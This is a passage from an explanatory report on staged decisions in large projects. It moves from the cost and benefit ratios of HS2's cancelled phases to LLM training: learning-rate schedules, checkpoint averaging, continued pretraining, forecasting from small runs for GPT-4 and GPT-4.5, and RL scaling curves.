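| 2b eastern leg | West Midlands to Leeds, with the new line cut back in 2021 to end at East Midlands Parkway | Planning |

On 4 October 2023 the government cancelled everything after Phase 1. It cited rising costs, repeated delays, a falling ratio of benefits to costs, and changes in travel since the COVID-19 pandemic. At the time, the department expected Phase 1 alone to cost between £45 billion and £54 billion in 2019 prices, against a budget of £44.6 billion.

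The phases worked, at least as a way to limit spending. By March 2024 the programme had cost £30.1 billion in 2019 prices, of which just £2.3 billion had gone on Phase 2. The government had kept the right to stop, and used it before major construction began in the north.

The department had already ordered work in the south, including Birmingham's Curzon Street station, which was designed with seven platforms, but the remaining services need only three. The department decided to build all seven anyway, because changing the plans would have cost more, and to leave four without the equipment trains need.

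HS2 Ltd, the public company building the line, had also ordered trains in 2021. It planned to run them in pairs of 200-metre units that would stop at long new stations in the north. Without Phase 2, the trains will leave the new line near Birmingham and continue on the existing West Coast Main Line, where the platforms are too short for a pair. A single unit has fewer seats than the trains now on that route.

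The shortened railway adds capacity south of Birmingham, but HS2 Ltd estimated that capacity between Birmingham and Manchester could fall by 17% as HS2 trains replace some of the existing ones. The new trains would also be slower on parts of the route, because they don't tilt on bends as the current ones do. The department had wanted HS2 to relieve this main line, which it expects to be full by the mid-2030s.

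Longer trains are one possible remedy, and ministers expect to decide on them by 2028, according to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026). They would require building work at some existing stations, such as Crewe and Preston. Cancelling Phase 2 may therefore lead to spending on alterations to the existing railway.

Pausing work also cost money, which in the terms used for AI models is a cost of staging. In March 2023, seven months before the cancellation, the department told HS2 Ltd to slow parts of the work to stay within annual spending limits. HS2 Ltd later estimated that this would add between £1.9 billion and £3.1 billion to the cost of Phase 1 in 2019 prices, although the department had yet to approve the figure. Pauses add to the cost because contractors have to send crews and machinery away and bring them back, and because the whole programme lasts longer.

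### What the remaining line is worth

By May 2026 the estimated cost of the line between London and Birmingham was £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion. That range combines past spending at the prices of the time with future spending at 2025 prices. In 2019 prices it is £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, compared with £35 billion to £45 billion in the 2020 estimate. Trains should start running between Birmingham and Old Oak Common, in west London, between May 2036 and October 2039. The full line to Euston, in central London, should open between May 2040 and December 2043. In 2020 the department had expected it to open between 2031 and 2036.

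Over the same years the official case for finishing the line improved. The National Audit Office's 2026 report brings together the department's estimates of the benefit from each pound spent:

| Assessment | Benefit per £1 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, Phase 1 | £1.20 | Building the first phase |
| 2020, all phases | £1.50 | Building the whole network |
| 2023, Phase 1 | £1.10 to £1.80 | Finishing the line instead of abandoning it |
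| 2026, Phase 1 | £1.50 to £6.40 | Finishing the line instead of abandoning it |
| 2026, Phase 1 with hindsight | £0.30 to £0.40 | Starting in 2020, had the department known today's costs |

Two features of the method explain the rise. The department follows Treasury rules and leaves out money already spent, which had reached £40.9 billion by September 2025. It also subtracts from the remaining cost whatever the government would have to pay to cancel, such as compensating contractors and making sites safe. HS2 Ltd estimated this cancellation cost at about £11 billion in 2023 and £33 billion to £58 billion in 2026. As of 2026, finishing the railway would cost another £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion.

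A ratio calculated this way is very sensitive to the cost of cancelling. For example, a railway line with £40 billion of benefits and £50 billion left to pay returns 80p in the pound. If cancelling would cost £30 billion, finishing costs only £20 billion more than stopping, and the ratio becomes 2. If cancelling would cost £45 billion, the difference is only £5 billion and the ratio becomes 8, even though the railway's benefits and remaining cost are the same.

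HS2 Ltd describes its cancellation estimate as highly uncertain, and there is no programme of similar size to check it against, so the £6.40 figure is unreliable. The department told the National Audit Office that ministers had relied on the ratio being above 1.5, not on the full range.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had examined the 2023 version of this calculation. In February 2024 it called the shortened HS2 "very poor value for money" and said that the total costs of Phase 1 significantly outweighed its benefits, according to Railnews' *HS2 now ‘very poor value for money’, says MPs’ report* (2024). The department disagreed with the report, according to the BBC's *HS2 now offers 'very poor value for money', MPs warn*. However, the department's most senior official had already told the committee that Phase 1 would be poor value if judged on its whole cost. The committee was judging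 the project on that whole cost, while the department was considering whether to carry on from where it stood. A project can be poor value on its whole cost and still be worth finishing.

The poor result came mainly from rising costs, not from the cancellation. Phase 1 alone was always a modest investment. With a return of £1.20 for each pound spent, costs could rise by only a fifth before they exceeded the benefits. They have roughly doubled, which would cut the return to about 60p if the benefits stayed the same. HS2 Ltd attributes the increase to underestimated costs, inflation, inefficient work and necessary items missing from the original plan. Its chief executive concluded in 2025 that construction had begun too soon. A decision point is of limited use if the design is not yet firm enough to give a reliable cost.

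The cancellation removed the reason for accepting a modest first phase. The department's 2020 case for starting mentioned that Phase 1 would make the rest of the network possible. If the whole network returned £1.50 for each pound spent and Phase 1 only £1.20, the later phases must have averaged more than £1.50 on the same estimates. This makes sense, because trains from Manchester and Leeds would have used London stations and tunnels already paid for in Phase 1. The National Audit Office found that most of the original benefits came with Phase 2. The government thus built the lower-return part first and gave up the higher-return part, although its estimates for the later phases rested on much less detailed plans.

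### Phases that work alone and phases that depend on later ones

In the previous section's worked example, an abandoned first stage had a fixed value. But the value of HS2's first phase depended partly on the later phases planned to follow it. When ministers used their right to cancel, they saved the cost of the northern lines but made the southern one less useful.

The first constellation in Chaize's design is a complete telephone network with less capacity than the later ones. If demand never grows, the operator has a small network of about the right size, plus some fuel it didn't need. Phase 1 of HS2 can also carry passengers without Phase 2, but its platforms, trains and London works are sized for a larger railway. Similarly, an AI model whose developer stops training early or restricts its release may or may not be useful without the stages that were meant to follow.

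Building ahead can be worthwhile. Suppose four extra platforms cost 100 while the builders are on site, but 250 if they have to return to a busy station later. Leaving interest aside, building them early is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them is above 100/250, or 40%. In February 2020 an independent review recommended completing the whole network, so the designers of Curzon Street had some reason to think the chance was above 40%.

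Such a calculation goes wrong if it assumes that the cost of the first phase does not affect whether the next one is built. The rising cost of Phase 1 was one of the government's main reasons for cancelling Phase 2, so the overrun also made it less likely that the extra platforms would get the traffic to fill them. A satellite operator is better placed because it expands when demand is high and money for expansion is easier to find. If demand is low, it loses only what it spent preparing to expand.

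The same problem arose on a smaller scale with HS2's speed. Engineers designed the track bed, bridges and tunnels for trains running at up to 360 kilometres per hour. In May 2026 the department reduced the maximum to 320 kilometres per hour to avoid expensive testing and the risk that the higher speed would not work. HS2 Ltd expects to save £1 billion to £2.5 billion, against about £1.3 billion in lost benefits from slower journeys. It will still complete the civil engineering to the original specification because that work is already under way.

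The government has also kept a cheaper option for extending the line further north. By March 2024 it had spent £224 million on land and property for Phase 2a. In January 2026 it announced that it would keep this land for a possible future line between Birmingham and Manchester, while selling what it no longer needs on the route towards Leeds. The decision also roughly halved the number of boreholes that HS2 Ltd has to fill in. Keeping the land ties up money and leaves some owners near the route uncertain for longer, but it does not commit anyone to building the line. As preparation for a later phase, it is more like a satellite's spare fuel than the four unused platforms in Birmingham.

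## Dividing a training run: learning-rate schedules and unfinished models

Whether a model whose pretraining stops early works well on its own, as Chaize's first constellation would, depends largely on the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the learning rate. Large steps quickly move the weights into a region of low loss but then keep overshooting its lowest point, while smaller steps let them settle. Developers therefore start with a high learning rate and end with a low one. A checkpoint from the middle of a run, while the rate is still high, performs worse than a model of the same size whose run was planned to end at that point.

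For years most developers lowered the rate with a cosine schedule. The rate first climbs to its maximum during a short warm-up, usually 0.1% to 0.5% of the run. It then follows half of a cosine wave, which Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, write in this form:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min) × [1 + cos(π(t − w)/(T − w))]

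In this formula t is the amount of training so far, w is the end of the warm-up and T is the planned end of the run. The minimum rate η_min is typically a tenth of the maximum. Since T affects the rate at every step after the warm-up, the developer has to choose the length of the run near its start. For a run of 10 trillion tokens, leaving out the warm-up, the formula gives:

| Tokens seen | Learning rate, as a share of the maximum |
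|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 91% |
| 4 trillion | 69% |
| 6 trillion | 41% |
| 8 trillion | 19% |
| 10 trillion | 10% |

After 4 trillion tokens, the learning rate in a run planned for 10 trillion is still at 69% of its peak, whereas a run planned for 4 trillion would have lowered it to 10%. A developer that wants to stop at 4 trillion can lower the rate quickly at that point. Continuing beyond 10 trillion is harder, because the rate is by then too low for much progress and raising it again does damage.

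### What a mismatched schedule costs

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind measured the effect of planning a learning-rate schedule for the wrong run length. They trained models for a fixed number of steps, using cosine schedules planned for 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times that number. The models were noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual run. A developer can therefore stop a cosine run as early as about 80% of its planned length without clear harm from the schedule.

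A model that stops early has also seen less text, which is a separate loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it by fitting a formula to the final losses of their runs, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model of 70 billion parameters, this gives a loss of about 1.94 after 1.4 trillion tokens and 1.97 after half as many. Both figures assume a learning-rate schedule that matches the length of the run. A checkpoint taken halfway through the longer run would have a loss above 1.97, because its learning rate would still be at 55% of the maximum.

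Such checkpoints may have misled researchers about how large to make their models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times more compute to build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that the earlier team had used the same schedule for all its models, so measurements taken partway through a run made short training look less effective than it was. Their own results suggested increasing both size and data by about 3.2 times. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using as much compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

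Two later analyses, by Porian and colleagues (2024) and by Pearce and Song (2024), concluded that the learning-rate schedule did not explain the disagreement. Hägele and colleagues summarise this work in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024). They report that training with a constant learning rate and no decay can reveal the best ratio of data to model size, although the models themselves then perform below their potential. A developer comparing two designs may therefore manage with checkpoints from the middle of a run. But those checkpoints will understate what the model can do, which matters if the developer has to decide whether it is good enough to sell or capable enough to be dangerous.

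### A schedule with a movable end

The warmup-stable-decay schedule lets the developer leave the length of the run open. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, proposed it under this name for a family of small language models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest. It has three parts:

- η(t) = η_max × t/w during the warm-up, while t is below w
- η(t) = η_max during the stable phase, from w until the decay starts at d
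- η(t) = η_max × f(t) during the decay, from d to T, where f falls from 1 towards 0

Neither d nor T affects the rate during the stable phase, so the developer can choose both when it wants to finish. It can also keep the checkpoint from just before the decay, resume from it later at the full rate, and finish again after more training.

Hu and colleagues tried this on a model with 36 million parameters, starting decays from three points in the same run. Each time, the loss fell steeply to or below the level of a cosine run of the same length. A decay lasting 10% of the total tokens gave the best results, while 2.5% was too short. They trained the MiniCPM models, with 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters, on about 1 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then decayed the rate, bringing the total to 1.1 trillion tokens.

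Hägele and colleagues compared the two schedules more systematically. With 210 million parameters, a decay over the last 20% of training performed almost exactly as well as the best cosine schedule. In a smaller model, the decay began to outperform the cosine schedule at a length between 10% and 20% of the run, and much longer decays helped little further. On a longer run of 20 billion tokens, a decay of only 5% nearly matched the cosine schedule if the rate followed 1 − √x, where x is the completed share of the decay. With 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark scores were 46.26 for the cosine schedule and 46.23 for the schedule with the 1 − √x decay.

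Their test of an 8-billion-parameter model covered only 12 billion tokens, so it gives little evidence about long runs of large models. Developers have since used the schedule at much larger scale. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5, used it. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run of 25 trillion tokens in which the learning rate began to fall after 20 trillion. These runs show that the method works in large models, but none of the three developers trained a second full-size model with a cosine schedule for comparison.

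The decay is also a convenient time to change the training data. Hu and colleagues finished one checkpoint of the larger MiniCPM model in two ways, once on ordinary pretraining text and once with high-quality text and worked examples mixed in. Both versions then received the same further training. The version with the richer mix scored 42.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 27.7 for the other, and 50.9 compared with 44.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the smaller model, the richer mix improved six of seven scores but lowered GSM8K from 34.2 to 31.8. A developer can therefore postpone choosing the final data and try several mixes from one checkpoint.

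### The price of four decision points

Suppose a developer plans to train on 10 trillion tokens and wants to judge the model after 2, 4, 6 and 8 trillion. At each decision point it copies the checkpoint, lowers the learning rate in the copy over a further 10% of the tokens seen so far, and tests the result. The main run continues from the original checkpoint at the full rate. The four branches need

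0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2 trillion tokens

which is 20% of the planned run. With cosine schedules the developer would need a separate model for each length. These would take 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 trillion tokens, twice as many as the main run.

The result is sensitive to the length of the decay:

| Method | Extra tokens | Share of the planned run |
|---|---|---|
| Branches of 5% | 1 trillion | 10% |
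| Branches of 10% | 2 trillion | 20% |
| Branches of 20% | 4 trillion | 40% |
| Separate cosine runs | 20 trillion | 200% |

If each decay branch adds a fixed share of the tokens trained so far, n evenly spaced decision points lengthen the run by n/2 times that share. Nine points with branches of 10% would therefore add 45%. Early branches add the least. Judging the model at 2 trillion tokens takes 0.2 trillion more, compared with 0.8 trillion at the last point. This fits Roberts and Weitzman's advice to begin with whatever gives the most information for its cost, provided that the early model is good enough to be informative about the later one.

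Researchers who compare training lengths save compute in the same way. Hägele and colleagues estimated that the Chinchilla experiments, which trained each model size for four different lengths, could have used about 2.4 × 10²³ calculations instead of 5.6 × 10²³.

If the developer stops at 4 trillion tokens, the branch produces a model trained on 4.4 trillion tokens with a properly lowered learning rate. The model is unfinished by the original plan, but it lacks only training on the remaining data. In terms of the earlier investment example, the branch raises the value of the partial product, so the developer loses less by stopping.

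Besides using extra tokens, the branches delay the main run by about a fifth if they share its chips. They also cover only pretraining, so if the decision depends on how well the model uses tools or resists misuse, the developer has to add some RL at every decision point for the test to be very informative.

### Averaging checkpoints instead of finishing them

A developer can avoid most of these branches by averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the stable phase. Tian and colleagues, a team at the Chinese company Ant Group and Renmin University of China, explain why this resembles a decay. Suppose that training at a constant rate starts from weights θ, makes the updates g₁, g₂ and g₃, and saves a checkpoint at the start and after each update. The average of the four checkpoints is

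θ − ¾g₁ − ½g₂ − ¼g₃

Later updates count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen linearly. The developer can imitate other schedules, including a cosine, by weighting the checkpoints unequally. The match is only approximate, because with smaller steps the model would have had different parameters when it computed g₂ and g₃.

To test the method, Tian and colleagues took a model with 16.3 billion parameters that had already seen 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant rate. They trained one copy on another 400 billion tokens with a decay, and another at the constant rate with averaging afterwards. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the decayed one. This suggests that averaging can match decay, but it's weak evidence that averaging is better, because they tested only one model and picked the best checkpoint from each branch. *Model Merging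 in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the two methods performed similarly, after branches of 250 billion tokens.

Hägele and colleagues had found that averaging checkpoints improved their 210-million-parameter model, but not as much as a real learning-rate decay did. The difference may come from the size of the models or from the stretch of training that the average covers, which mattered most in Tian and colleagues' experiments. Averaging can also hurt performance when the checkpoints are too far apart. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) covers all 55 pairings of 11 checkpoints from the Chinese model Baichuan 2. Neighbouring checkpoints usually combined well, and in one case the average scored 56.65% on a Chinese exam benchmark, compared with 54.98% for the later checkpoint alone. Averages of distant pairs could score much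 lower than either checkpoint.

Nvidia used averaged checkpoints to track Nemotron 3 Super's progress during training without running separate learning-rate decays. In the stable phase, the averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than individual ones across 12 benchmarks. This gap roughly measures how far an ordinary mid-run checkpoint understates a large model's ability. It narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, but Nvidia still chose an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as its final pretrained model.

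In the worked example, averaging would eliminate almost all of the extra 2 trillion tokens, and the developer would pay mainly for storage and testing. But averaging checkpoints trained on the ordinary data mix cannot show what a special final mix would add. Both of Tian and colleagues' branches used such a mix for their 400 billion tokens, so even the averaged model needed its own branch.

### Restarting a finished model

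A developer may also want to continue training a finished model, for example to add a year's worth of new text. By then the learning rate is low, so the model adapts slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it adapted best when they raised the rate and let it decay again, but the higher rate also made the model forget some of what it had learned.

They reduced the forgetting through replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new. For their largest test they trained a model of about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, an older English collection, and then on 300 billion from a newer one called SlimPajama. Each batch in the second phase contained either no old data or 5%. They compared the results with a model trained from the start on both collections:

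| Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Continued without replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Continued with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Retrained on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Resuming with replay therefore gave an average loss 0.02 higher than retraining did, and the update used half as many tokens. The average benchmark scores were also close, at 47.68 and 48.00. On MMLU, however, where random guessing gives 25, the continued model scored 28.8 and the retrained one 37.8. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the cause was the limited amount of training data. They ran each experiment only once, so the result could also be partly due to chance.

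A larger change in the training data needs more replay of the old data. In one experiment, continuing to train a smaller English model on German text raised its loss on the old data from 2.17 to 3.56. With 25% replay, the loss rose only to 2.33, and the average loss over both languages equalled that of full retraining.

Restarting a finished model can raise its loss even when the data stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues also restarted the smaller model on the same collection it had just finished. Raising the learning rate to its original maximum increased the loss by as much as 0.1, and raising it to twice that maximum increased the loss by 0.2. The model recovered slowly. A developer that expects to continue training should therefore keep a checkpoint from before the decay. Resuming from that checkpoint discards the training done during the decay but avoids having to raise the rate.

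The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its model DeepSeek-V2. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek went back to a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay. The new version was much better at writing code and kept most of the original's general language ability. DeepSeek could build this second product without repeating the first part of the training.

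### Models that become harder to train

An old checkpoint may also learn new things more easily than the final one, because networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) presents evidence that longer pretraining on general web text can lower a model's performance after fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it to a task. But it also cites a 2022 study in which longer-trained models transferred better to new tasks. The effect probably depends on how long pretraining lasts and what the developer does next.

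*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) asks whether larger models escape the problem. The experiments found that the number of tokens before plasticity loss sets in grows with the number of parameters N according to a power law:

D_onset = k × N^a, with a below 1

Greater size therefore delays the loss but does not prevent it. If a were 0.5, for instance, a model 100 times as large could train on only 10 times as many tokens before the loss began, but a developer following the Chinchilla rule would train it on 100 times as many. Larger models would then come closer to the limit, or pass it, even though the limit had risen. The loss also appeared in ordinary training on an unchanging mix of languages, so new data is not its only cause.

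The paper presents its conclusion about standard language models as tentative, and nobody has shown where the limit is for a frontier model. If the law holds at that scale, the option to continue training loses value as the run gets longer. A mid-run checkpoint could then be a better starting point for a new purpose than the finished model, although it has learned less.

### Choices that stay fixed

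As with K2-Horizon, the architecture and the vocabulary are much harder to change between stages than the data. Trained weights are useful only in the arrangement they were trained in, and the model would have learned nothing about the vocabulary entries added by a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

A tokenizer chosen early can become inefficient when the purpose of the model changes. Hu and colleagues found that the larger MiniCPM model's tokenizer averaged 3.73 bytes of Chinese text per token, compared with 1.87 for that of Meta's Llama 2. For English, the two were within a tenth of each other. A developer that began with the Llama 2 vocabulary and later wanted a Chinese model would need about twice as many tokens for the same text. Ibrahim and colleagues kept their English tokenizer when they moved to German, but they warn that doing so could limit a model's performance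 as the new training data becomes less like the old.

Developers can also enlarge a model after training has begun. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) compares four ways of growing a small model into a larger one. The best was to stack copies of its trained layers into a deeper model and continue training. A 7-billion-parameter model grown this way needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary one reached after 300 billion, about 35% fewer. Another method, LLaMA Pro, adds layers for each update and trains only those, which protects the model's existing knowledge.

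The stacking experiments show a faster way to reach a model size chosen in advance. They don't establish that growth works equally well at any time, which would let a developer sell a small model first and decide later whether to enlarge it. The paper includes guidelines on when to grow a model and by how much, so the timing matters. Growing a small model at the end of its own long run is a harder test, because its learning rate is low by then and it may have lost some plasticity. The 7-billion-parameter result is also far below frontier scale. For now, developers unsure how large a model they need have better evidence for extending training at one size than for enlarging the model partway through.

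## Scaling up in large steps: from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

Developers that want a much larger model usually train a new one from scratch, so their main decision point comes before the large run. It is useful only if they can learn enough about the result from small runs. OpenAI has typically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that ratio, even a trial run with 1% of the new model's training compute would use about as much as the entire previous model did.

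### What small runs revealed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts from much smaller trials. A very large run leaves little room to tune its settings by trial and error, so OpenAI built training methods that behave predictably at every scale. Its staff then trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve to their final losses:

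L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any of its partial results, and it closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. If a full run costs $100 million, a first-stage trial at one ten-thousandth of the compute costs about $10,000.

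But customers don't buy a low loss, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. This time the small models used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast concerned the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of problems:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, so the negative logarithm of its pass rate is 2.30. If each tenfold increase in compute halves this number, it falls to 0.29 after three increases, which corresponds to a pass rate of 75%.

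The method cannot be used on a problem that the small models never solve, because their pass rate is zero and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Leaving out the hardest problems is more serious than that error when deciding whether to build the large model, because an ability that small models lack entirely may be the main reason for or against building it.

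Results from small models can also wrongly suggest whether a larger model will do better or worse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calls for tests whose results change predictably with scale. Such tests would improve the forecasts, but a developer cannot choose which abilities will matter to its customers or to an attacker.

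### Training GPT-4.5

OpenAI's next large step in pretraining was GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow. In a recorded conversation with other members of the team in 2025, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team could not have trained the model on exactly the same software and hardware setup as GPT-4.

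The team therefore did several large trial runs before the main one, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. These trials tested whether new methods would still work at scale, which a curve fitted to tiny models cannot establish. During the main run, the team tracked many statistics besides the loss and kept improving both the training method and the computer systems.

The trials did not prevent a fault in the main run. With certain data, the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, followed a rarely used path through the code and accessed the wrong part of memory. Timewell, a Japanese company that also summarised the conversation, reports that the team first suspected its own more complicated code and ranked the real cause as the least likely explanation. This one bug had caused several problems that seemed separate. Weights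 & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, describes the result as silent correctness failures, meaning that the program kept running but its calculations were wrong.

Small stages are unlikely to reveal faults this rare. If a fault would occur at random ten times in a full run, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial with 1% of the compute. A developer can run more trials, but some problems will appear only in the large run.

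The team did learn things that would be useful whatever happened to GPT-4.5. Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. In the investment example, this knowledge corresponds to part of the value left in a disappointing project.

### A large model that few could afford to use

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview for developers and ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Its system card, OpenAI (2025), described the model as the company's largest and most knowledgeable yet. Altman warned, however, that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

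Developers paid $75 for every million tokens they sent to GPT-4.5 and $150 for every million it produced. These prices were 15 to 30 times those of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model (Fortune, 2025). GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it through its API, the interface that lets other companies build on a model. In April OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API. It did so in July, less than five months after developers could first build on the model.

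GPT-4.5's pretraining had probably gone about as well as expected. tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters that Meta released over eight months in 2024. GPT-4.5 did as well as this trend predicted, or slightly better. The check is rough because it applies a trend from one company's models to another's, but it suggests that the disappointment had more to do with cost and competition than with a failure of scaling.

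Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. He said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. OpenAI has not confirmed his account. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of GPT-4.5's scores would not have been enough for a good decision, because OpenAI also needed to know how well a smaller rival model would perform by the time GPT-4.5 was finished.

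### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found a better use for additional compute. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers RL and all other training after pretraining. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training much more productive, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

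In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 needed about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Tripling the post-training would add $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the pretraining. With the new methods, a developer could reach the same performance with about $20 million of pretraining and the original $2 million of post-training. These figures are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

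OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute for experiments, because every test of a post-training method takes longer on a larger model. Anthropic was ahead at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model let OpenAI make faster progress with methods it was still learning to use.

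If OpenAI had committed in advance to another tenfold increase in pretraining, it would have missed this opportunity. Judging by the company's overall spending, GPT-5 still probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections, and found separately that most of the 2024 compute went to experiments.

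The advantage of post-training was also temporary. If a developer starts with post-training compute at 1% of pretraining compute and multiplies it by ten every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites, the two are equal after eight months. Tripling post-training then takes as much compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected the next generation to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

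### Forecasting the results of reinforcement learning

Once RL takes a large share of the budget, a developer needs forecasts for that phase too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) looking for a suitable curve. They settled on a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

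R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's pass rate after C hours of RL, R₀ is its starting pass rate and A is the ceiling it approaches. At C_mid the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted that the pass rate would level off at 64.5%, and it levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, would have predicted 100% from the same data. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours, and it stayed accurate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

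Fitting a curve can prevent a bad choice at an early decision point. Imagine two training recipes that both start at a 20% pass rate and both have B equal to 2. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 65% but needs 6,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 44% | 34% |
| 8,000 | 48% | 49% |
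| 16,000 | 50% | 59% |
| 32,000 | 50% | 63% |

A developer that compared scores after 4,000 hours would keep the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. For instance, letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling.

Their method works less well for deciding whether to continue a run. They generally needed a third to a half of the run before they could predict the rest, and in the earlier investment example, even a perfect test halfway through the budget brings no net gain. The forecasts are more useful for choosing between recipes. They chose theirs using runs of up to 16,000 hours before committing to the 100,000-hour run.

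The curve also fits only stable recipes. The starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 chip-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. And 100,000 chip-hours is small by current standards. Reflection's four weeks of RL on 10,500 chips for Beam come to about 7 million.

### Abilities outside the training data

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, but developers usually want to forecast performance on other tasks too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts across several kinds of task with Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts held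 up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

They also compared the sigmoid with a simpler rule, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Around the midpoint of a sigmoid the two are almost identical, because there

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × [½ + (B/4) ln(C/C_mid)]

For the second recipe in the table, the straight-line rule gives 58% at twice the midpoint and the sigmoid gives 56%. At four times the midpoint, they give 74% and 62%. A developer with data only from around the midpoint could hardly tell which forecast to believe. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, both rules fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other copy levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

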